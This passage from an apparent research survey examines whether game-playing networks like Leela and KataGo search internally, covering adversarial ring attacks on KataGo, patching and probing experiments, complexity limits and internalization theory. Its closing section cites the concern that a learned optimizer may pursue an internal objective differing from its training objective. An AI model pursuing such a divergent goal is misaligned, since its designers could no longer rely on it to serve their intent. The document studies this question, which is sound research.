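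A shortage of layers seems less likely to explain the ring attack. Adding a small number of ring positions to training stopped the original adversary, and amateurs can learn to recognize the danger. Wang and colleagues also compared two positions that differed by one stone, which either completed or broke the ring. The network's internal activity differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26, and retraining changed the same channels. This suggests the network can learn to handle rings with the layers it has. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack.

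The success of retraining suggests that the network had seen too few examples, since large rings are rare in ordinary games. But new variations of the attack still worked after nine rounds of attack and defense, so the number of examples is not the whole problem. The network apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning a rule that covers them all.

Grupen and colleagues suggest that the errors they found in small games may also explain the attacks on Go programs. Unreliable values in unfamiliar positions are a plausible explanation. Disagreement between policy and value is a less convincing one, because KataGo's two outputs seem to fail together. The value output predicts an easy win while the policy does not favor the moves that would save the ring.

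Search has trouble correcting this. Suppose one move saves the ring and another gains a few points elsewhere. The network gives both moves a value of 0.98 and continues to overvalue the ring for the next ten moves of the attack. Every simulation that stops within those ten moves returns about 0.98, and averaging more of them does not help because they all contain the same error. The search can detect the danger only by reaching positions where the capture is complete or so close that the network recognizes it.

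This also affects training, because the policy learns almost nothing from a search that values all moves about equally. The result of the game could correct the value output, but only if the opponent captures the ring. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network and also overvalues the ring, so only a different opponent is likely to attack it. This may be why an adversary that loses to amateurs found a weakness that KataGo's self-play had missed.

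## Look-ahead found inside Leela's policy network

A network's moves do not show whether it calculated a combination or recognized one, so four studies have looked for calculation directly by reading and altering the numbers inside Leela's policy networks while they choose a move. Jenner and colleagues, Cruz, and Sandmann and colleagues studied the T82 network, and Lin and colleagues studied the newer BT4. The results are good evidence of look-ahead in certain tactical positions, but much weaker evidence of internal search, which would also require the network to evaluate alternatives and choose based on the result.

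### Three methods on one puzzle

Jenner and colleagues explain their methods with the knight sacrifice on g6 described earlier, where a pawn takes the knight and a rook mates on h4. They count each player's turn as a separate move, so the mate is the third move.

T82 keeps 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and each of its 15 layers updates them. The score of a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores future moves in a similar way. If so, h4's activations should contain information about the mate while the network is still choosing the knight move.

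Activation patching tests whether the network relies on what it stores on a particular square. It requires a second, nearly identical position in which the sacrifice no longer works. In this puzzle, the two positions differ only on h6. The researchers run the network on the altered position and save its activations. They then run it on the original position, but replace one square's activations at one layer with the saved ones before the remaining layers run. If the probability of the knight move drops, the choice depended on what that square stored at that layer.

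In the early layers, h6 matters most because it is the only square where the inputs differ. In the last layers, g6 matters most because the network computes the knight move's score from that square. In the middle layers, h4 matters most, although it plays no part in the knight move itself.

Attention-head ablation tests how information travels between squares. Each layer of T82 runs 24 parallel attention calculations, called heads, and each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares. Setting a weight to zero cuts the connection between those squares. Jenner and colleagues cut the connection that brings information from h4, the third move's square, back to g6, the first move's square.

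Probing tests what the activations contain. A probe is a small separate model that learns to read a particular fact from them. This one receives the first move's target square $t_1$, here g6, and predicts the third move's target square $t_3$, here h4:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\big(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\big).$$

The activations on square $y$ are $h_y$, and the probe learns the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the number $c$. The formula has the same form as an attention score, so the probe can compute little more than a single attention head.

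The methods complement each other because a probe may find information that the network never uses, while patching shows that a square matters but not what it stores.

### The choice of puzzles and the size of the effects

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept those that T82 solves but a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, does not. T82 had to give each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%, and the small network had to give each at most 10%. To ensure that the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, they also required the small network to give it at least 50%. (Cruz and Sandmann and colleagues, who reuse the procedure, put the small network's thresholds at 5% for the player's moves and 70% for the reply.) About 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40, remained.

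They chose the altered positions in a similar way. A program tried adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece, and kept changes that ruined the solution according to T82 but hardly affected the small network's choice. This focuses the test on what T82 computes and the small network does not.

The researchers measured effects in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a move with probability $p$. Replacing the activations on the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 other squares, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, averaged 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

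One attention head, head 12 of layer 12, had a much larger effect than any of the other 359. Cutting only its connection from the third move's square to the first move's square lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting all of its other 4,095 connections had much less effect. In most puzzles, the drop from cutting the one connection was smaller than 1.5, so the network must often get the information by other routes or do without it.

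Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do from its new square. By inspecting attention patterns, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 heads that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from moving information out of that move's target square, except back to the square the rook came from. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. Of the study's results, this comes closest to showing that the network evaluates a future position, although it may only be representing which squares the piece would attack.

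After layer 12, the probe identified the third move's target square in 92% of puzzles. A probe trained on a copy of T82 with random parameters did so in 15%.

T82 therefore represents a likely future move and uses it to choose the present one, which is the definition of look-ahead. However, the result depends on the kind of position. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the full collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. In the other 17% of selected puzzles, most effects were smaller, and the special connection in head 12 mattered less than the head's other connections combined.

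The puzzles were also selected to have a single winning line that T82 finds, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions, where several moves may be reasonable. The condition on replies also removes positions where the player has to prepare for several good replies, which are the positions where searching differs most from following one line.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

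Cruz (May 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. The network's representation of future moves weakens with distance. Patching the fifth move's square clearly affected the network's choice in many groups of puzzles. For the seventh move, the effect was small, and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Cruz's summary that T82 processes information up to seven moves ahead therefore describes an outer limit. The seven moves include both players' moves, starting with the one the network is about to play.

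How much a future move matters depends on whether successive moves go to the same square. Cruz sorted the puzzles by this pattern and found the largest effect when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere. The effect was smaller when all three moves go to different squares, and smallest when the player's next move captures the piece the opponent has just moved. This order held for the third and fifth moves, but only partly for the seventh.

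Head 12 of layer 12 also works across different distances, carrying information to the first move's square from the squares of the third, fifth and, weakly, seventh moves. If the network had memorized each combination as a whole, there would be no particular reason for one head to do this. But the head is also specialized, mattering most in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in other positions. Cruz describes the mechanism as general pattern matching and says that the experiments cannot distinguish a sophisticated form of it from true planning.

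Probes can find the target squares of the opponent's moves, but replacing the activations there has no clear direct effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the opponent's replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious. Second, the experiments were set up to find moves that lose probability, but in a search, hiding the opponent's best reply should make the player's first move look better.

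Internal search also requires considering more than one line. Cruz looked for puzzles with two candidate first moves, each with a probability of at least 30%, where the network made confident predictions about how both would continue. The two lines had to use different squares, and the correct line could not end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million puzzles qualified, and the groups shown in the results contain 36 to 111 puzzles each.

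Replacing the activations on the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers alternatives. The result does suggest that T82 represents two continuations at once and that each affects the choice. But the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so when two moves share most of the total, lowering the score of one raises the probability of the other. The network could score both moves independently and still produce this result.

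The attention weights fit that explanation. In these puzzles, head 12 connects the third move to the first within each line, with no significant connections between lines. It did connect lines in positions that Cruz composed by hand, where two first moves both force mate. In one of these, T82 chose neither mate even though the head still weakly connected the relevant squares, so finding a future move inside the network does not guarantee that the network will play for it.

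### Playing strength layer by layer

Sandmann and colleagues (2025, revised in 2026) studied such failures by reading a move from every layer, numbered 0 to 14. For each layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the policy output. Each layer could then play chess by always choosing its top move.

| Moves read after | Elo |
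|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and then gains 1,151 points in the last three layers. The late rise begins at layer 12, which contains the main look-ahead head.

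These ratings probably understate what the middle layers contain. The policy output was trained to read only the last layer, so it may fail to decode information that an earlier layer stores in another form. At layer 10, the third move's square already has a strong effect on the final choice, yet the moves read from that layer earn a rating of only 1,082.

One of their examples resembles the knight sacrifice on g6 with colors reversed. Black gives up a knight on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h6. The input stage favors queen moves, and the early layers favor captures. After layer 6, the knight move ranks first, with a probability of 27%. A queen check that loses the queen ranks first at layers 9 and 10, and a premature rook move to h6 does at layer 12. The full network gives the knight move 88%.

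The method produces a favorite move at every layer, whatever that layer is computing, so a changing favorite does not show that the network is searching through candidates one after another. Sandmann and colleagues interpret the sequence of favorites as a series of increasingly complex rules of thumb. Across 10,000 positions from computer games, the middle layers' ranking of the moves has almost nothing in common with the final ranking. The late layers therefore reorder the moves rather than simply becoming more certain about an early choice.

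### Solutions that the last layer overrides

In many puzzles, the correct move ranks first at some intermediate layer but falls from first place in a later layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks.

Some of these solutions could be accidents, since reading a move from every layer gives the correct move many chances to rank first. But in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, so only the final feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, displaces it. The errors also follow a pattern, as about 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network instead plays a quiet move (neither a capture nor a check).

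Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead still worked. In 85.9% of the puzzles they could test, patching the third move's square had more effect than nearly all patches on random squares. The probe correctly predicted the third move's target in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so part of that gap may exist only because their third moves are harder to guess.

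They also tested whether the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first after layer 13, and cut the connection in head 12 that brings information back from the third move. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other connections. Also cutting the matching connection in a head of layer 13 raised the figure to 44.4%.

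These figures are minimums, because information can travel by other routes. But in more than half of the puzzles, the intermediate solution may have come either from look-ahead through other heads or from a pattern that doesn't need look-ahead. The study's title, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, implies that look-ahead produces the right answer, which the experiments establish for only some of the puzzles.

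### Steering the network away from safe moves

To find out what overrides the solutions, Sandmann and colleagues calculated how much each layer's favored moves would change scores such as king safety and threats, which they took from the handwritten evaluation function in Stockfish 8. Early and middle layers tend to favor attacking moves, while the last layers increasingly favor protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

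For each score, they then calculated the average change in activations that would make the full network favor moves with a higher score. They subtracted this change from the activations to weaken the preference. The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, where the subtracted change was half as large as the typical activations.

With this setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Random directions helped far less. The preference for safe moves is therefore a cause of many of these failures.

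It is less clear from the experiment whether the network recovered a solution it had already calculated. The same setting also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice, so any push toward forcing moves should help. Sandmann and colleagues found that the directions that best separate forcing moves from quiet ones do tend to work better, but that the direction for the opponent's threats works better than this trend would predict.

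The steered network was tested on puzzles but not in full games. Solving more puzzles may not make it stronger in full games, as BT4's further training on puzzle solutions showed.

### A fault in the fit

As described earlier, the training target would put almost all its weight on the correct move in these positions, so the override does not come from the target. Sandmann and colleagues also measured how closely the last two layers match that target, using the cross-entropy from AlphaZero's loss function, where a lower value means a closer match.

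| Puzzles | After layer 13 | After layer 14 | Layer 13 closer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 1.716 | 2.223 | 77.5% |
| Solved | 1.026 | 0.523 | 7.3% |

The last layer makes the fit worse on forgotten puzzles but much better on solved ones, lowering the average across both sets from about 1.21 to 0.98. An adjustment like this can persist through training even though it ruins thousands of solutions, because the network uses the same parameters for every position and is trained to do well on average. In ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad, a preference for safe moves probably helps even more often.

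So a network distilled from search can represent the correct answer internally and still not output it. This also makes puzzle scores harder to use as a measure of calculation. The network may play a wrong move because of how it combines its calculations with its general preferences, and it may find a right move partly because one of those preferences happens to favor it.

### Separate pathways for competing moves

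Lin and colleagues (April 2026) tried to trace the calculation through all of BT4. They trained a simplified substitute for every attention and feed-forward step. Each substitute has 16,384 components, called features, and builds its output from the few that are active, only 30 on any square. Some features are easy to interpret, such as one that is active exactly where the opponent has a knight. Other interpretations are less certain, such as that of a feature they describe as marking squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate, which fits 64.5% of its activations.

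The substitutes are approximations. They capture more than 60% of the variance in every step's output, but what they miss could include important parts of the calculation.

To trace a move, the researchers remove features one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the move's probability most. They then connect two features if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than 10%. The connected features form a pathway from the position to the move.

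A pathway in BT4, a different network from the one Jenner and colleagues studied, supports their main finding. In a mate in two that begins with a knight sacrifice on g6, features active on h4 represent the rook's coming attack. A feature in the last layer brings this information to g6. Other features encode that a pawn defends g6, which lets the opponent take the knight.

The pathways for different moves are mostly separate. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves, measuring overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. In randomly chosen positions the overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, compared with 0.17% for features drawn at random. It fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move and rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

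The pathways also have little influence on each other. In positions where the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but those on the other move's pathway by only 1.8%.

Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. Some of the separation follows from the network's design, because the policy output computes each move's score from that move's own squares. They found that the influential features are concentrated on those squares in the later layers, so two moves with different squares would have different features however the network chose between them. Still, the low influence between pathways suggests that BT4 mostly scores its candidates separately and compares them only when it turns the scores into probabilities. Lin and colleagues used a broader sample than the puzzle studies, but they did not test whether the pathways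 contain future moves.

### The missed mate in one

The main example in Lin and colleagues' study is a position where BT4's top move is not the immediate win. White can checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen, which is protected by a bishop on d3. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, and gives 35.8% to a pawn capture on g7.

The network represents the facts that make the mate work. Three features represent the bishop on d3 controlling h7, and cutting their connections between the two squares lowers the probability of mate to 23.4%. Another feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. It is not active on h7, and copying it there lowers the probability to 9.3%.

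The error seems to involve White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. Without the pawn, the probability of the mating move rises to 91.7%, and removing the feature that detects the pawn raises it to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that the pawn makes the queen on h3 appear safely defended, which biases the network toward a cautious move.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The feature that detects the pawn comes from the first layer, so removing it is almost the same as removing the pawn, and the similar result is not surprising. A direct test of the next link, suppressing a feature connected with exchanging queens, raised the probability of mate by only 3.6 points, compared with about 62 for removing the pawn feature, so most of the pawn's effect must occur some other way.

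A search that examined the position after each candidate move would have avoided this mistake. It would have found that Black is in check with no legal reply after the mating move, without needing to judge the position. BT4 evidently did not choose its move this way here. It finds more than 99% of mates in one, so the example does not show that the network never checks its moves this way. But an unrelated pawn is more likely to disturb a choice made by weighing many features than one made by examining moves systematically.

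### Testing for internal search

If a network chose its move by evaluating the position after each candidate, its choice should agree with what it predicts when given those positions directly. Sandmann and colleagues made this comparison using T82's value output.

| Predicted chance of winning | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| From the puzzle position | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| After each legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities | 23.0% | 70.4% |
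| After the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network plays. Comparing these two positions, one move ahead, would therefore have corrected the choice, but a single evaluation of the earlier position does not reflect the difference between them.

The predictions from the puzzle position suggest the same thing. A search that passes back the value of the best move should give a prediction close to the last row. Instead, the value output stays near the average over the moves the policy might play, and below it for solved puzzles. A well-fitted value output should also have been higher, because the training games used search, which would nearly always find these solutions.

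The forgotten puzzles were selected because T82 fails them, so they do not rule out internal search when it succeeds. The policy output might also use the result of a search that the value output does not use. But the value output shows no sign of such a search on the solved puzzles either. A small external search corrects most of the failures. With the same network, Leela finds the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when it searches eight nodes and in 92.0% when it searches 128.

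The evidence for internal search also doesn't establish that the network compares the opponent's replies, which a search must do because a move is only as good as its result against the best reply. Copying BT4's feature for a defended square lowered the probability of a queen move to that square, which shows that a possible recapture can affect a move's score. However, simple evaluation functions also penalize moves to defended squares without searching. A better test would use first moves that succeed against one reply and fail against another. If the network compares replies, hiding the one that refutes a move should raise that move's probability.

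Learned tactical patterns could produce much of the evidence for look-ahead. Suppose T82 has learned a feature that activates on h4 whenever a rook could mate there if the h-pawn left its file. A probe could decode the rook's move from this feature, patching h4 would make the network less likely to play the sacrifice, and an attention head could carry the information to g6. The network would be looking ahead in the sense defined at the start, but without working out the position after the sacrifice and the capture.

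Cruz's finding that one head serves several distances makes it less likely that the network stores many separate patterns, but it could still be combining a smaller set. Cruz suggests testing positions outside the training data, or chess with slightly different rules. Mészáros and colleagues showed that another chess transformer chooses much worse moves on such boards, but they did not measure its internal calculations. Repeating the patching experiments on these boards would show whether T82's look-ahead heads still connect the right squares when the familiar patterns are missing.

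## How much search must a network carry internally?

Experiments inside Leela's networks found look-ahead in some tactical positions but did not settle whether the networks search. It is tempting to answer the question from the outside instead. A network rated around 2,300 with one evaluation per move must surely be searching somewhere in its layers, because chess seems too hard to play that well in any other way. Written out, the argument is:

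1. Strong play depends on consequences many moves ahead.
2. Most positions in a game are new, so the network cannot have memorized their consequences.
3. Therefore the network must work out the consequences itself, within its one evaluation.

Both premises are largely true. The conclusion does not follow from them, although a weaker version of it might.

### New positions and old patterns

The best move often depends on distant consequences. Whether a sacrifice works, for example, depends on positions several moves later. It is less clear that playing at master level requires accounting for them, since many positions have several good moves. Networks without search do worst where a single long line decides the game, as in ladders and mates in five.

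The evidence against memorization is solid. Schultz and colleagues found that about 10% of the positions in their model's test games also appeared in its training data, but almost none of the positions between moves 20 and 50 did. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network has 270 million parameters and was trained on 15.3 billion labels, about 57 per parameter, so it could hardly have stored even its training labels one by one.

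But a rule can cover positions nobody has seen before. Nim's binary rule lets a player tell, without generating any continuations, that piles of 3, 5 and 6 are lost for whoever moves next. Fraenkel (2006) used Nim to argue against the common view that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. Nim games of moderate size have more possible moves than chess, yet the winning strategy is very easy.

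Whether a game has such a rule can depend on small details. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine, 2012) describes two games played on a graph, a set of points joined by lines. In both, one player tries to connect two given points and the other tries to stop this. A fast method finds the winner if the players take turns claiming lines, but there is almost certainly no fast method that always works if they claim points, as in Hex.

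Nobody knows an exact rule for chess or Go, and Fraenkel thinks chess is unlikely to have an easy one, but good play needs only approximate rules. A player who has learned from earlier games that an exposed king tends to get mated can use that knowledge without working out new consequences. For a distilled network, the search during training worked out the consequences, so the network only has to recognize which kinds of position led to which results.

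In some positions, however, one distant stone or pawn reverses the result. Patterns need more and more exceptions to cover such positions, and eventually a procedure that works through the sequence of moves takes fewer parameters than the list of exceptions. So if a network reliably handles many new positions of this kind, it probably does calculate something about the moves ahead. Its rating alone doesn't show how often it does so.

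### Six hundred evaluations against one

The network's size limits how much it can calculate. BT4 evaluates each position once with 191 million parameters, while the search it learned from ran a network of about 100 million parameters 600 times per move. If computation is proportional to parameter count, the search used about 300 times as much computation per move.

The difference in sequential steps is larger. BT4 has 15 layers. If the teacher also had 15, like the similarly sized T82, its 600 evaluations ran through up to 9,000 layers, and each new simulation could use the results of earlier ones. BT4 cannot be repeating that search, because it would have to complete each evaluation in a fortieth of a layer.

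Smaller searches might fit inside the network. The table below gives rough estimates, assuming 30 legal moves per position, one stored number per square, one layer to make each move and one to compare the alternatives at each level. A real network may well need more than this. For comparison, T82 passes 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers from one layer to the next.

| Search | Final positions | Numbers to store them | Layers to generate and compare |
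|---|---|---|---|
| Every legal move | 30 | 1,920 | 2 |
| Every move and every reply | 900 | 57,600 | 4 |
| Every sequence of three plies | 27,000 | 1.7 million | 6 |
| Three candidates at each of four plies | 81 | 5,184 | 8 |
| A single line of seven plies | 1 | 64 | 7 |

A full search of three plies needs only six layers, but storing its final positions would take about 35 times as many numbers as T82 has. Searches that consider every move therefore reach the limit on width before the limit on depth. The width limit isn't exact, because a network could store only the squares that change or pack several facts into one number. A selective search is easier to fit: one that considers three candidate moves at each of four plies would leave seven of the 15 layers for judging the final positions. Those judgments would have to be cruder than the teacher's, because the teacher used its whole network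 for each one.

Training may not produce a search even when the network has room for one. The shallowest search in the table compares every legal move, yet BT4 gains 92 Elo points when program code does this by running the value network on each resulting position. BT4's internal computation is therefore not as good as that comparison. Ruoss and colleagues' small networks also gained little from having more than eight layers.

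### What complexity theory rules out

Perfect play in chess, Go and Hex is hard on boards of arbitrary size. According to Demaine's survey, deciding who wins from an arbitrary position on an $n \times n$ board is EXPTIME-complete for chess, and also for Go when the position involves ko, the rule against repetition, so any algorithm for either problem needs exponential time on some positions. Hex is PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it in polynomial memory but probably not in polynomial time.

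A fixed transformer takes far less than exponential time on every board, so it cannot play perfectly on all of them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a stricter limit in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. If a transformer has a fixed number of layers and computes with numbers whose length is proportional to the logarithm of the input size, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems with a polynomial number of gates, each of which counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold.

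*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that these circuits can multiply, divide and sort. But they probably can't decide, for graphs of every size, whether a path connects two points. A Hex player wins by completing such a path, so on a large enough board a fixed transformer might not recognize that the game is over. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. That would include the convolutional networks used in Go.

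The theorems describe how difficulty grows with the board, so they settle little about an 8×8 board. Demaine points out that standard checkers is finite, so in theory a program can play it perfectly in constant time. The same is true of chess. Merrill and Sabharwal say explicitly that their result leaves small inputs open. Much of the theory concerns the difference between a fixed number of layers and one that grows with the logarithm of the input size. For the 64 squares of a chessboard, the base-2 logarithm is 6, and BT4 already has 15 layers.

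The hardness results also concern perfect play in the worst case. Their proofs use specially constructed positions that encode logic problems, and a network can lose from every such position and still play ordinary games at master level. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), who proved an early hardness result for Go, wrote that it had no automatic relevance to games that start from an empty board.

The complexity results apply to the teacher as well as the student. A search fixed at 600 evaluations also takes far less than exponential time, so it too must fail on large enough boards. If the results implied that a raw network needs an internal search to play well, they would also imply that AlphaZero needs more than its tree search.

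The theory is more useful for comparing kinds of calculation. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) cites a proof that finding a forced win within $k$ moves is PSPACE-complete if $k$ can grow with the board. For a fixed $k$ the problem is much easier. A mate in two exists if some move works against every reply, and a circuit can check all the combinations at once, using the same number of layers for any board size. Fixed depth therefore doesn't by itself prevent a network from doing this calculation, although the number of gates grows quickly with $k$.

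Longer lines of play on larger boards eventually require more layers or more runs of the network. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a transformer can solve a wider range of problems if it repeats its layers more often on larger inputs and has enough blank positions to use as working space. Results surveyed by Kolaitis and Sengupta in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) show that transformers also become strictly more powerful when they can write down intermediate results and read them back. Chess policy networks like BT4 neither repeat their layers more often on larger inputs nor write down intermediate results.

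### Training on results and training on written-out searches

AlphaZero's training data leave out the lines its search examined, but Schultz and colleagues trained a language model on such lines. They began with a 2.7-billion-parameter model that could already follow the rules, list the legal moves and estimate a value for each. They then trained it further on a mixture of 60% ordinary examples and 40% search trees written out as text.

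To build each tree, the model starts with the most promising moves, expands them into new positions, evaluates those positions and passes the results back to the root. The prompt sets the depth and the number of moves at each level. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. Its playing strength rose with tree size up to the largest tree tested, which had four moves at each of two levels, or only about 20 positions beyond the root.

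In one example, the model first prefers a move to d6. It then writes out the three most promising moves, looks one step further along each, and switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. In the text, the search changes the choice, but a model can in principle write one thing and base its answer on another. Altering a value in the written tree would help show whether the final move depends on it.

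The method still relies on learned evaluation as well as calculation. The values in the training trees came from Stockfish, so each one already summarizes a search. The model learned to combine these values in a small tree of its own, much as AlphaZero's search program combines the outputs of its value network.

Schultz and colleagues also tested the original model with an external tree search. In chess, the search added 68 Elo points at 100 simulations and 340 at 2,000. In Connect Four, it added 244 points at 100 simulations, though the player without search used a slightly weaker way of scoring moves. So even a model that writes out a value for every legal move had not learned everything a modest search could add.

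A model can also learn to search without seeing any examples. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer that looks for a goal hidden at the end of one branch of a tree. At each step it sees its current position and its history, and moves down a branch or back up. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

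The researchers proved that the transformer, when trained on trees of depth one and then depth two, learns depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before going back to try another. One attention head tracks the branches already tried, and another detects dead ends and makes the transformer turn back. The resulting policy also works on deeper trees. If some branches are more likely to contain the goal and later rewards count for less, the transformer learns to try the more likely branches first.

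This result applies to a simplified network that runs again at every step and can read everything it has done so far. A chess policy network must choose its move in a single run, with no record of failed attempts. The proof therefore shows that reward alone can produce a search procedure, but not that training can fit one into a single run.

### The theory of internalization

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, study how a network can absorb a slow procedure that it once carried out in many steps. Let $h_\theta$ be a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $P(h_\theta)$ be a procedure that calls this network repeatedly. A network of the same kind with new parameters $\theta'$ internalizes the procedure if it is faster and

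$$h_{\theta'}(x) = P(h_\theta)(x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

Tsilivis and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero in these terms. $P$ plays out the rest of the game with tree search, then returns the move probabilities from the first search and the winner of the game. The network is trained to predict both. Samuel's checkers program also fits the definition, with a weighted sum of board features as the network and a search of a few plies as the procedure.

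AlphaGo Zero's raw network never internalized the search in this strict sense, since it was about 2,130 Elo points weaker than the full player with search. Even if a new network matched the old search exactly, a search guided by the new network would usually be stronger again, so the gap would reopen. This may be why the gap between raw networks and search players in Hex persists until the search player approaches perfect play.

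The definition covers the outputs and the running time but not the method, so a network can internalize the procedure equally well by getting the same answers from a table, a formula or an internal search. A looser version requires only that the network's average error be nearly equal to the procedure's, so their answers can differ. Anthony and colleagues' raw Hex network may be an example, because it matched a 10,000-simulation search in strength but probably chose many different moves.

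To see what method a network learns, Tsilivis and colleagues used a simple counting task. The network receives a starting number and a series of numbers to add, and always keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. With $n = 7$, a start of 3 followed by 5, 6 and 4 gives 1, 0 and 4. The series contained up to 25 numbers, and the researchers compared three kinds of training:

| Training | What the network sees | Result |
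|---|---|---|
| Direct | The input and the final answer | Failed |
| Written steps | Every intermediate number as well | Succeeded, including on unusual inputs |
| Internalization | Written steps, removed one at a time | Often succeeded, but less often on unusual inputs |

The networks in this comparison had four layers, far fewer than the 25 steps. Internalization sometimes worked with a single layer. With about the same total number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones, and networks with 25 layers did poorly even though they had one layer for each step. The networks therefore do not seem to reproduce the written steps one layer at a time.

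Earlier work that Tsilivis and colleagues cite shows that a transformer can simulate $T$ steps of any process with a fixed set of states in a number of layers proportional to $\log T$. It combines neighboring steps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on, so 64 steps take six rounds. In principle, a network could therefore assess a long forced sequence, such as a ladder, in far fewer layers than the sequence has moves.

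However, the general method needs width that grows with the square of the number of states. A counter that tracks remainders after division by 7 has seven states, while a chess game can reach around $10^{43}$ positions. Chess also involves choices by both players, unlike this kind of process. A network could use such a shortcut only where a few facts about the position determine how the line continues.

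Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that internalization can make learning possible where direct training is too hard. The task is to determine whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers know of no efficient way to learn this directly from noisy examples, and gradient-based methods have trouble even without noise. A simplified one-layer transformer learns to answer correctly on every input when the training examples first include the running result after each relevant bit and these hints are then removed one by one.

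It is unclear how far this applies to AlphaZero. Like the direct method, which failed at counting, AlphaZero does not train its network on the steps of the search that produces its targets. But its targets become harder gradually, because each new search starts from evaluations that already reflect earlier searches. Tsilivis and colleagues tried a similar schedule, in which the network learns to skip more and more steps. AlphaZero may benefit from its repeated rounds for the same reason, though nobody has tested this.

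The poorer results on unusual inputs seem more directly relevant. Accuracy on these inputs fell as the researchers removed more written steps, even when accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed high. Mészáros and colleagues' chess network also chose much worse moves on unfamiliar boards. A distilled network can match a procedure on the kinds of inputs it trained on and still lack the procedure's ability to handle new cases.

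### When would training favor a learned search?

Whether networks learn to search also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. It calls a trained network that does this a mesa-optimizer. The paper's main concern is that a mesa-optimizer's internal objective might differ from the one used to train it.

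"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that many networks are probably not optimizers. Developers usually spend far more computation on training a network than on each use of it, so it makes sense to do most of the optimization during training and leave the network with good rules of thumb. But the paper says this approach does not scale to Go, chess and shogi, and that a network without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well.

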